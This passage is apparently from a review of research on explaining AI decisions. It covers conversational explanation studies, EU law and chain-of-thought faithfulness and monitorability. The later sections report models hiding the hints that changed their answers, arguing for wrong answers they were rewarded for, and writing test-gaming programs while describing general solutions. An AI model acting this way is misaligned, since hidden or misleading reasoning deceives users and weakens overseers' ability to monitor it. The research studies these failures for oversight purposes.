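These are large differences, but the questions were about facts that either interface could supply, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for patient 49. Two questions about the most important features accounted for nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard, where finding the answer took several steps. The study shows that typing a question is quicker and more reliable than searching through tabs, but not that anyone could afterwards predict what the model would do. The system failed to resolve six of more than 1,000 messages, generally requests like "more description", which the Lisp advisor of the 1980s had been designed to handle.

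By then DARPA had finished the programme it announced in 2016. In a 2021 retrospective, Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions alone. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. The teams also found explanations more helpful when the AI system was wrong. These findings come from many different systems and tasks and concern explanations in general, so they don't isolate the effect of letting users ask questions.

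In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of dialogue. Participants first guessed whether each of ten people earned more than $50,000 a year, knowing nothing about the model they would study. They then saw the model's predictions for altered versions of these people, with explanations. One group got every explanation at once in a report. The other clicked on questions, such as what would happen if a person's occupation changed, and read the answers in a chat window. At the end, both groups had to predict the model's output for the original ten people, without explanations.

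The group that chose its questions did better (*p* = 0.004). The statistical test pairs each of its 53 members with each of the 54 in the other group, and the reported result implies that the member who asked questions did better in about 65 per cent of the pairs. The two groups did not differ in how well they thought they understood the model, so the benefit would not have shown up if users had only been asked for their impressions.

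The sample calls for some caution, because Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed 107. They removed, among others, people who justified their final predictions by "work life balance", a meaningless feature that the explanations always listed as least important. The researchers treated this as a sign of inattention, but these people could equally have read the explanations and misunderstood them. If that happened more often in one group, removing them would distort the comparison.

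Within the question group, people who asked more about individual features predicted the model better, with a correlation of 0.51. The content of the questions may matter, though careful participants probably both ask more and learn more. In 20 recorded human dialogues about unfamiliar objects, *Explain with, rather than explain to* (2025) found that listeners who asked for an object's name tended to remember it better, but this evidence has the same limitation.

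### Free conversation about an explanation

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) tested a fuller conversation than clicking on prepared questions allows, with human experts playing the part of the program. Participants chose which of three image classifiers would be most accurate on new pictures. The classifiers had given identical answers on the pictures shown, so participants had only the explanations to guide their choice. They chose better and trusted the explanations more after talking freely with an expert.

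Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, tried to replace the expert with a chatbot. Only 60 conversations with experts existed, too few to train on, so they had a model that processes images and text write its own training conversations, 2,000 at a time. A second program removed the replies it classified as false, and the model trained on the rest. They repeated this process five times. The second program classified only 79.5 per cent of test statements correctly, so some false replies must have remained.

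Sixty people then took the classifier test before and after one of three activities. Twenty talked to the trained chatbot, 20 talked to the original model, and 20 read the explanations for 15 minutes. How much people improved depended on the group (*p* = 0.007), and those who used the trained chatbot did best. But the researchers divided each group among four kinds of explanation, which left only five people for each combination.

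For the test, Zhang and colleagues chose pictures for which the more accurate classifiers had the more reasonable-looking explanations. Participants could therefore do well by learning to recognize a sensible explanation and choosing the classifier that had one. With different pictures, people using the same skill might choose an inaccurate classifier because its explanation looked plausible. The researchers acknowledge that such explanations aren't always faithful to how a classifier works, and say they were testing whether people could understand the explanations.

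*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) found no measurable benefit from conversation. The researchers deliberately trained a model of bicycle hire on too little data, so that it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more customers in high winds. All 42 participants saw charts of how each feature affected the predictions. Some could also question a chatbot that had access to the model, while the others had a page of written questions and answers. Both groups took the final tests without the chatbot or the page. The chatbot group answered 50 per cent of questions about the model correctly, compared with 47 per cent for the other group, and identified 34 per cent of the model's weak spots, compared with 31 per cent. The chatbot group's own predictions of bicycle hire were slightly worse. None of these differences was statistically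 significant.

The study had only 42 participants, so chance could easily have hidden a moderate benefit. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change the result, because the differences were so small, but they are too confident. The study also had no group without help, so both forms of help may have been useful, or neither.

These studies disagree partly because they compared conversation with different things. The TalkToModel study used a dashboard in which healthcare workers couldn't find the answers, and Mindlin and colleagues used a report that gave people everything at once. The bicycle study used a written guide that covered common questions from a trial run. Conversation may help most when people would otherwise struggle to find what they need, and add little when a writer has already anticipated their questions. No study has yet tested this by varying the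 alternative while keeping the model, the task and the chatbot the same.

### Conversation and over-reliance

A person who understands a model should know when to ignore it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people, who each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They answered alone first, then received an AI system's advice and could change their answers. The advice was right 70 per cent of the time. One group got no explanation of the advice, and another got explanations through a dashboard. Two groups used chatbots with menus of questions, and one of these chatbots also addressed the reasons people had given for their first answers. The last group could type anything to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which ran the same explanation tools and put the results into its own words.

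The table gives average percentages. The second column covers cases where the participant was wrong at first and the advice right, and the third covers cases where the participant was right at first and the advice wrong.

| Explanation | Final answer agreed with the advice | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 35 | 57 | 62 |
| Dashboard | 86 | 50 | 29 | 65 |
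| Menu chatbot | 89 | 60 | 23 | 67 |
| Menu chatbot using the person's reasons | 85 | 52 | 26 | 64 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 89 | 48 | 11 | 63 |

Every kind of explanation made people follow the advice more often, including when it was wrong. People who talked to the GPT-4 chatbot were the worst at resisting wrong advice, and did significantly worse than those with the dashboard. They also spent the longest on the study, averaging 62 minutes against 34 for the dashboard group, so haste doesn't explain their results. The differences in final accuracy were not significant, and every group would have done better by accepting all the advice, so deferring to the system was more reasonable here than it looks. But a check that works 11 per cent of the time would be of little use to a bank that employs people to catch the system's mistakes.

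He and colleagues report in their abstract that the menu chatbots gave people a better understanding than the dashboard and more trust, but they found no significant difference on either in their tests. The GPT-4 group scored significantly worse on what they call objective understanding. They measured this by asking people which three features had most influenced their own decision, and comparing the answer with SHAP's ranking for the AI system. Someone who understood the system perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score, so the result on wrong advice is the stronger evidence against the chatbot.

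Weld had told Davey that talking with a system "rightfully" builds trust. In the experiment by He and colleagues, trust grew but the ability to tell good advice from bad did not. The researchers suggest that explanations gave people an illusion of understanding, and that fluent conversation strengthened it. Weld and Bansal had noted psychological evidence that merely reading an explanation of a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true. The result is harder to reconcile with DARPA's finding that explanations helped more when the AI system was wrong. A highlighted patch of background in a picture can expose a mistake at a glance, whereas a list of reasons for refusing a loan may look sensible whether or not the decision is right.

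### Correcting a misread explanation

Even a faithful explanation can leave someone with a false belief. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. They showed each person three explanations of one applicant's score: the importance of each feature, the smallest changes that would raise the score to a target, and curves showing how the score would vary with one feature at a time. They asked the same four questions about each explanation, although no explanation contained the answers to all four.

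People rarely said that an explanation didn't contain the answer. Seven of the nine took the features in the smallest change to be the most important, though this doesn't follow. If a refused applicant would have got a loan with £2,000 more income, income may have been the easiest thing to change, while her debts contributed most to the refusal. Several people also assumed that a feature which had lowered the score had to increase. All nine judged importance from the shape of the curves.

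Giving people all three explanations together didn't reliably help, because they tended to keep using the one they liked. An ordinary chatbot that fetched the right explanation for each question didn't reliably help either. One person read the importance scores and still believed the features in the smallest change were the important ones. The chatbot had given a correct answer without explaining what was wrong with the person's earlier belief.

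Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that checks each question against a description of what the current explanation can and can't show. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot tells the user why and provides one that can. They tested it on 316 people, who saw either importance scores or curves. One group had no chatbot, another had a version that only pointed out the limits, and a third had the full version. Afterwards, without a chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about new applicants. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

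Among people who saw importance scores, those without a chatbot recognised 28.7 per cent of the unanswerable questions, those with the limited version 49.7 per cent, and those with the full version 65.7 per cent. For the curves, the figures were 16.4, 34.3 and 60.6 per cent. The full version also improved answers to the questions that the explanation *could* answer, from 67.6 to 80.4 per cent correct for importance scores, which suggests that it did not just teach people to answer "cannot tell" every time.

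The people without a chatbot spent about six minutes less on the study, so the chatbot users' extra time with the material could explain some of their advantage. Time can't easily explain the gap between the two chatbots, because their users spent almost the same amount. The trial had no group with an ordinary chatbot, and the evidence that such chatbots fail to correct misreadings comes only from the nine interviews.

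### What European law requires

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22). The court held that data protection law entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be. This standard excludes both plausible inventions and accurate records that nobody can follow. It does not require a conversation. A customer given only the counterfactual might well mistake it for the main reason, as seven of the nine interviewees did. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear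 and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of the decision. It covers high-risk uses such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date from which this right would apply, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

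## Whether reasoning written before an answer shows how the answer was reached, 2022 to 2026

Before they answer, many language models now write text that looks like the explanation European law requires. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. If a bank gave a model a loan application, the model might write that the applicant earns £28,000, that she already owes almost a third of that, and that another loan would stretch her, before giving its verdict, "refuse". Because the chain of thought comes first, it could have helped to produce the verdict, unlike an explanation requested afterwards.

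### What a model does with its own writing

Each word a language model writes becomes part of its input for the next word. If someone asks it for 17 × 24, it can write "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", and then it only has to add the two results. Without writing these steps, it would have to compute 408 in its activations alone. The written steps help produce the answer, much as scrap paper helps a person calculate.

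But a model can also write lines it doesn't need. It may have arrived at 408 before it wrote "17 × 20", so the lines would show a correct method that it didn't use. In the loan case, the model might settle on a refusal as soon as it reads that the application arrived at 1:10 a.m., then write three sentences about debt that don't affect the decision. Those sentences would be a rationalisation even though they come before the verdict. Or the hour might lead the model to write harsher sentences about debt, and those sentences might cause the refusal. The text would then be a cause of the verdict but would still omit the hour, which is the reason the applicant needs.

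By 2022 researchers had found that models answered better when a prompt asked them to reason step by step. Developers have since trained reasoning models to write at length before answering. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain that this training rewards the final answer and does not grade the reasoning directly, so the reasoning changes only insofar as it helps to produce a rewarded answer. This training therefore does less than training on human explanations to make a model write what a person would have written, and the model's reasoning may include things that a person would leave out of a polite explanation. The training also doesn't reward the model for giving a complete account.

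Users of commercial chatbots mostly see a summary of this text. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, displayed summaries in 2024 and hid the full reasoning. Anthropic showed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, though only as a research preview according to *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, and switched to summaries with its next models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's R1 can read the full reasoning. A summary can leave out true reasons that the full text includes. The tests below used the full text, so their results may be too favourable for what an ordinary user reads.

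### Biased prompts and shortened reasoning

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tested chains of thought much as Nisbett and Wilson had tested shoppers. They changed something in the prompt that should not have mattered and looked at both the answer and the reasons given for it. According to Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, the study found that the wording of a prompt could bias a model's answers and that the model's explanations did not reveal the source of the bias.

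This method shows that a cause is missing from the text, but not whether the text affected the answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by cutting each chain of thought after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and making the model answer from what was left. Suppose a model writes five sentences and then answers "B". If it also answers "B" when it has only the first sentence, the other four probably didn't matter. If its answer keeps changing until it has the fourth sentence, the added sentences probably did matter. If a high share of the shortened chains across many questions already lead to the final answer, that suggests the model writes its reasons after the conclusion is settled.

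The researchers also inserted mistakes into the written reasoning. If someone changes "340" to "350" in the multiplication above, a model that uses that reasoning should answer 418. A model that still answers 408 either did not use the line or corrected the error, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

Lanham and colleagues were careful about what cutting can establish. A model that settles on its answer early may still describe accurately how it got there, just as someone can solve a sum in her head and then write out the steps. And text that does affect the answer may leave out an important influence, as with the harsh sentences about debt. Whether the text affected the answer is therefore a poor guide to whether it misleads. A later study, *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), supports this caution. It reports that models gave the same answer with and without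 reasoning mostly when they started with a strong belief about the answer, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more common when that belief was weak.

### Hints that changed the answer

In 2025 Anthropic applied Turpin's method to two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes six types of hint. In some, the prompt mentioned that a Stanford professor favoured an option, or the user suggested one and asked what the model thought. In others, the prompt included the answer and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system. When a model chose the hinted option, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check whether the chain of thought referred to the hint.

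One of Anthropic's illustrations is a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer: (A) red meat, (B) dietary fat, (C) fish or (D) obesity. A model first answers D. The researchers then ask again, adding a line of data that marks C as correct, and the model writes a long argument about fish and answers C. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so the added line caused the model to switch answers. A faithful chain of thought would mention that line, perhaps only by noting that the prompt seems to give C as the answer. A chain of thought that contains only the argument about fish is unfaithful, and it would mislead readers into expecting the model to choose fish even without the added line.

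Averaged across the types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and R1 mentioned it 39 per cent of the time. For more troubling hints, such as the one about unauthorised access, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. The unfaithful chains of thought were on average substantially longer than the faithful ones, so brevity can't explain the omissions.

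Anthropic suspected that the models would mention hints more often if they relied more on their reasoning, so it trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming to increase that reliance. The rate of mentioning hints at first rose by 63 per cent of its starting value on one set of questions and 41 per cent on another. It then levelled off at 28 and 20 per cent respectively, despite further training.

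In a further experiment the researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to choose them more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint in less than 2 per cent of its chains of thought. Often it wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. Lipton had feared in 2016 that explanations tuned to satisfy users could mislead in this way, but here the researchers had rewarded only the answers.

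Anthropic acknowledges that nobody normally gives a model the answers to a quiz, and that it tested models from only two companies. The questions were also easy enough for a model to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the chains of thought may have had little to do with the answers.

### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompt. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", using facts such as the locations of places and the release dates of films. They removed pairs where the same answer could be correct for both questions, then asked 15 models each question ten times, telling them to reason step by step and answer yes or no.

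A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model had to be right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other. It also had to favour either "yes" or "no" across the whole group of similar questions, and its errors on the pair had to be in the same direction. For example, a model that answered "no" ten times out of ten to one question and five times out of ten to its reverse would just meet the first condition. Careless slips would rarely produce such a pattern, since they should affect both questions equally.

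In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro. It reasoned that the river is in India and the salt flat in Argentina, and that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern, and answered no. By the same argument, it should have answered yes when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. Instead it wrote that neither is south of the other in any practical sense because they are on different continents, and again answered no. Either chain of thought would look reasonable to someone who read it alone. Over 200 attempts at each question, the model answered no 99 per cent of the time to the first and 63 per cent of the time to the second.

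The rates varied widely between models:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before any chatbot training | 3.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 0.04 |

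Models trained to reason at length did best, and the last figure represents only two pairs. It can't be compared with the 75 per cent of cases in which the same model left out Anthropic's hints, because the two studies divide by different totals. Anthropic counted only answers that a hint had influenced. Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including those in which the model had the relevant facts and no bias to disclose, and a model could score zero on their test while still leaving out every hint in Anthropic's.

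More reasoning didn't always help. When the researchers raised the limit on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning from 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) to 64,000, its rate went up slightly. The model had often declined to answer for lack of information under the lower limit, but under the higher one it kept writing until it had made up a reason to answer yes or no.

Some of these contradictions may be innocent, because reversing a question might lead a model to recall different facts, and its written reasoning could still show how it reached each answer from them. This remains possible for about half of the unfaithful pairs (a median of 52 per cent across eight models), in which the facts changed but the style of argument did not. But in a median of 18 per cent, the argument changed without such a change in the facts, as with the river, so differences in recall can't explain those pairs. Measurements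 inside the models also found traces of the bias before the reasoning began. However, Arcuschin and colleagues say their evidence that the answers came first is preliminary.

Researchers also found that on harder problems, taken from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, models sometimes reached the right answer by a step that doesn't follow. One problem asks for which *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single combination for *n* = 2, found that it failed, and wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards, though it had written no such examination. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it judged the deduction invalid. The answer was correct, so the model must have reached it by some means other than the written argument,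 perhaps a good guess.

### Reasoning that is too hard to do unwritten

These tests mostly involve questions that a model can answer without writing out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues, from universities, institutes and several leading AI companies, argued in 2025 that harder tasks are different because the model must write out its reasoning to complete them.

Their argument rests on how a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all leading language models, passes information along. On each run, numbers move up through a fixed stack of layers, and results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only as a written word, which is fed in at the bottom on the next run. If a network has *L* layers, each able to carry out one step of reasoning, and a task needs *S* steps that must follow one another, the model has to write at least *S*/*L* − 1 words before it can answer. With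 100 layers and 1,000 steps, that is nine words. A real chain of thought will be much longer than this minimum, since one word holds far less information than the activations that produced it.

The calculation shows that some of the reasoning must go through the text, but not that anyone can read it. Korbak and colleagues argue that people can, because models are first trained on an enormous amount of human writing and so tend to use words in their usual senses. They conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks, today's models must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which difficult tasks forced models to reveal their reasoning.

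This is a good reply to the claim that chains of thought are mere decoration, but only the work the model actually does has to go through the text, and that may be much less than the question seems to require. A model might need a thousand steps to solve an advanced physics problem but very few to copy the answer from a hint. Anthropic found that its models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which is consistent with the argument. Korbak and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the text may contain only part of the reasoning, even on hard tasks.

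Korbak and colleagues wanted to catch AI systems planning something harmful, and an elaborate plan probably does require written reasoning as working memory. Most requests for an explanation concern simpler decisions. A loan decision based on income, debts and an address takes few steps, so a model could make it without writing anything, and the reasoning it writes before the verdict may not be how it decided. That reasoning may still be accurate, because models often write out reasoning they could have done silently, but Korbak and colleagues regard this habit as much less dependable than a need to write the reasoning out.

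### What models can solve without writing

How difficult a task must be before a model needs to write out its steps depends on the model. One that has memorized 17 × 24 = 408 needs no steps, and one with better shortcuts needs fewer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, examines how well models reason when they must answer without a chain of thought. This ability improves as the perplexity of the base model (the model after its first training on text) falls, meaning that it predicts text better. Some changes to the network's design also improve it. OpenAI calls the ability an imperfect proxy for how much an observer can learn from reasoning text, but expects that text to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

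According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, but a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text.) If the figures are right, Korbak and colleagues made their case during a long period when this source of models' ability to reason without writing had hardly improved, but it has since improved a good deal. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence that perplexity and this ability improve together, and asks all the leading companies to publish how long a task their models can complete without written reasoning.

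Design changes affect the calculation above more directly. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", which passes information through the same layers more than once before the model writes a word. Three passes through 100 layers would allow 300 steps, so a task of 1,000 steps would need at least three written words instead of nine. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. He also expected that chains of thought might become harder to monitor for unrelated reasons, which agrees with what OpenAI published about perplexity two months later.

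None of this refutes the argument from necessity, which applied only to tasks beyond a certain difficulty. Korbak and colleagues had warned that fewer tasks would require written reasoning as models learned to do more reasoning in their activations. OpenAI's findings indicate that this is happening, and that it results from ordinary progress in predicting text. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) reported from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

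### Training the reasoning to be informative about the answer

Even if models need to write down less of their reasoning, developers might still train them to write down more. Choosing what to reward is difficult because rewarding text that people like would favour plausible explanations, whether or not they are accurate. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's output that the question does not.

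The model tries each question several times, writing a chain of thought and an output each time. The method then measures how probable each output is after the reasoning that led to it, and how probable the same output is on average after all the chains of thought for that question. The reward is

(1 / length of output) × [log P(output | question, its own reasoning) − log (average of P(output | question, each sampled reasoning))]

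Suppose a model tries a question four times. One of its outputs has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward, ignoring the division by length, is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If all four chains of thought consisted of remarks like "I should consider this carefully", the output might have a probability of 0.3 after each, and the reward would be log 1, or zero.

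Anwar and colleagues concentrated training on the least informative three-quarters of the chains of thought, so that the model couldn't raise its average by improving those that were already good. They also penalised the model if the same chain of thought began to lead to different outputs than before training. Without that penalty, the model could turn ordinary words into a private code for its answers, as the two beer-rating networks could.

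The reward depends on whether the text predicts the output, and a false reason can do that as well as a true one. "Her debts are too high, so I will refuse" predicts a refusal as well as "she applied at 1:10 a.m., so I will refuse". If the model would refuse this application however it reasoned, no chain of thought can earn a reward, because the question alone predicts the output. Anwar and colleagues want text from which an observer can tell what the model will do, which they accept is a weaker aim than a complete account of the computation.

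The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to write shorter reasoning, since long reasoning is expensive. Another model scored its chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage (whether they contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output), and the researchers multiplied the two scores and took the square root. On a set of difficult science questions, the training to write less lowered the average from 3.794 to 3.480. The new training recovered 56 per cent of that loss, bringing the score to about 3.66, while keeping 80 per cent of the saving in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24 per cent of the loss. Simply rewarding longer reasoning did about as well in this experiment, so the result is weak evidence for the method.

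A programming experiment provides better evidence. Before the training, the model usually wrote programs that passed the tests it could see without solving the problem, and its reasoning often described a general solution that the program did not contain. An observer model that read only the reasoning caught 1.4 per cent of these programs. After the training it caught 37 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. For a comparison model that learned to write equally long reasoning, the observer caught 3.9 per cent, so length explains little of the gain. The trained model also produced far fewer such programs, and the share that worked rose from 11 to 49 per cent, so its reasoning became more accurate partly because it had begun to do what it described.

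The method also helped with a model whose reasoning had not been damaged. On three collections of harmful requests, an observer read part of a chain of thought and predicted whether the answer would be safe. The training raised the observer's balanced accuracy from 64 to 75 per cent, from 68 to 73 and from 65 to 70, where guessing would give 50, although the reasoning had become shorter. To check that the model was not just copying its answer into the reasoning, the researchers deleted the copies they could detect, and the observer's accuracy hardly changed. But the reasoning had no more measurable influence on the answers to these requests than before. The observer's predictions improved mainly because the model less often wrote a plan to comply with a request that it then refused.

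Anwar and colleagues used a version of the cutting test to measure influence more finely. They extended a chain of thought one passage at a time and looked for any passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. When a smaller OpenAI model judged whether people in everyday disputes had behaved wrongly, 15 per cent of its chains of thought contained such a passage before the training and 18 per cent did afterwards. When the prompt also nudged the model towards one answer, the share rose from 24 to 32 per cent. Each group had about a hundred cases, so chance could account for either increase. The chains of thought had also roughly doubled in length, which gave them more opportunities to contain an influential passage. Even after the training, at least two-thirds of them had no passage that the researchers could show had this much effect on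 the verdict.

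## Whether explanations given after an answer are true of the model, 2023 to 2026

A model writes its chain of thought before the verdict, but the refused loan applicant asks "why?" after the chatbot has written "refuse". The chatbot's reply can't have helped to produce the verdict, so researchers would learn nothing by cutting it short, as they did with chains of thought. Instead, they have to change the application and check whether the model behaves as its explanation implies.

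### Inserted words that explanations left out

In an early version of this test, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues added a word or two to the input of T5 models they had trained on human explanations, including those in e-SNLI (*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, 2023). In one pair of sentences, the first described a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered that the first neither implied nor contradicted the second, because not all men are tall. When the researchers added only the word "blue" to describe the suit in the second sentence, the model answered "contradiction" and explained, "A man is not a tall person." The explanation didn't mention the suit's color.

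The researchers trained an editing network to find such words by proposing four insertions at each of four places in the text. They also tried random adjectives and adverbs. An explanation failed if the answer changed and none of the inserted words appeared in it. For one model, they found an insertion that changed the answer for 67.31 per cent of the e-SNLI test pairs. The model then gave new explanations, and 55.03 per cent of those explanations left out the inserted words. The failure rate was therefore 37.04 per cent of all the pairs, the highest on e-SNLI. The highest rate on a set of common-sense questions was 59.04 per cent.

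These figures are not overall rates of unfaithfulness, because a longer search would have found more failures, and an explanation could mention the inserted word but be wrong about everything else. It is also unclear how much the meaning of the inserted words mattered, because the models' answers were easily changed. Inserting random adjectives and adverbs was enough to change the answers to 35 to 39 per cent of the e-SNLI pairs. A faithful explanation might sometimes have been that an extra adverb changed the answer, but the training data contained no explanations of that kind.

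The researchers also built new inputs from the reasons the model gave. For another pair, the model had answered "neutral" and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When the researchers gave it "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a pair, it answered that the second followed from the first. The stated reason was therefore not enough to lead the model to its original answer. On a task of picking the sentence that violates common sense, up to 40 per cent of explanations failed this test.

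### Whether such tests measure more than consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argued in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that none of the existing tests, including those for chains of thought, measured faithfulness. The tests only compare a model's outputs with one another and don't examine how the model produced them. A model might use one set of weights to answer and another to explain, and its explanations would still pass if they agreed with its answers whenever someone checked.

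For example, the bank's chatbot might refuse people who apply at night, and might separately have learned to mention the hour whenever an application arrives before six. It would pass a test that moved the woman's application from 1:10 a.m. to noon, even though its explanation had no connection to the refusal. It would fail a test on an early riser whom it refused because of her debts, since it would still mention the hour. The objection is therefore right that one pass doesn't prove the explanation is connected to the decision, but a coincidence of this sort becomes less likely as the test cases become more varied. The objection also doesn't apply to explanations that fail the test. If the word "blue" changed the answer, an explanation that omits it is incomplete, regardless of how the model's weights are arranged.

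The tests did not agree with one another. Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight of them on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples for each task. On e-SNLI, the smallest Llama 2 model passed the word-insertion test on 65 per cent of examples and a version of Turpin's test on 1 per cent. Some of the gap may arise because the first test concerns explanations given after an answer and the second concerns chains of thought, but the results for chains of thought alone ranged from 1 to 58 per cent. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) report in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that two more recent measures can also disagree substantially.

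As a step towards the model's internal workings, Parcalabescu and Frank compared the parts of the input that affected the answer with the parts that affected the explanation. They used SHAP to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer and converted the contributions to shares. They did the same for every word of the explanation and averaged the resulting shares. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of shares, which is 1 if the proportions match and 0 if they are unrelated.

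Suppose the shares for income, debts and hour are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for the refusal, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the explanation. The score is

(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0) / (0.663 × 0.707) ≈ 0.43

where the numbers underneath are the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows. On the three tasks in the paper's main results, no model averaged more than 0.25 for explanations given after the answer. That is low, though some mismatch may be harmless, since a model needs certain words just to write a grammatical sentence. A high score wouldn't prove much either, because a model could draw on the same words to make a decision and to misdescribe it. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that their own score still measures self-consistency.

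### Predicting a model's next answer from its explanation

People who ask for an explanation often want to know what the system will do in the next case, and explanations that are consistent with its behaviour help them predict it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues measured this consistency in 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

The researchers started with seven public datasets on heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and traffic dilemmas. A typical question describes a man between 40 and 50 with normal blood pressure and a certain type of chest pain, and asks whether he has heart disease. The model gave an answer and an explanation, and the researchers varied which came first. They then had the model answer a similar case from the same dataset, usually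 one that differed in no more than two features. These similar cases, 1,000 from each dataset, served as the counterfactuals.

A second model, the predictor, received the first case, the answer to it and the similar case. It predicted how the first model would answer the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers averaged the results of five predictors and calculated the normalized simulatability gain:

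NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, meaning the explanations removed 30 per cent of the errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made prediction worse. The improvement is divided by the original error rate because a predictor that is already right 90 per cent of the time can't improve by more than ten percentage points.

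All 18 models had gains of between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent. The table gives percentages for six of them. The last column shows how often all five predictors were wrong when they had the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
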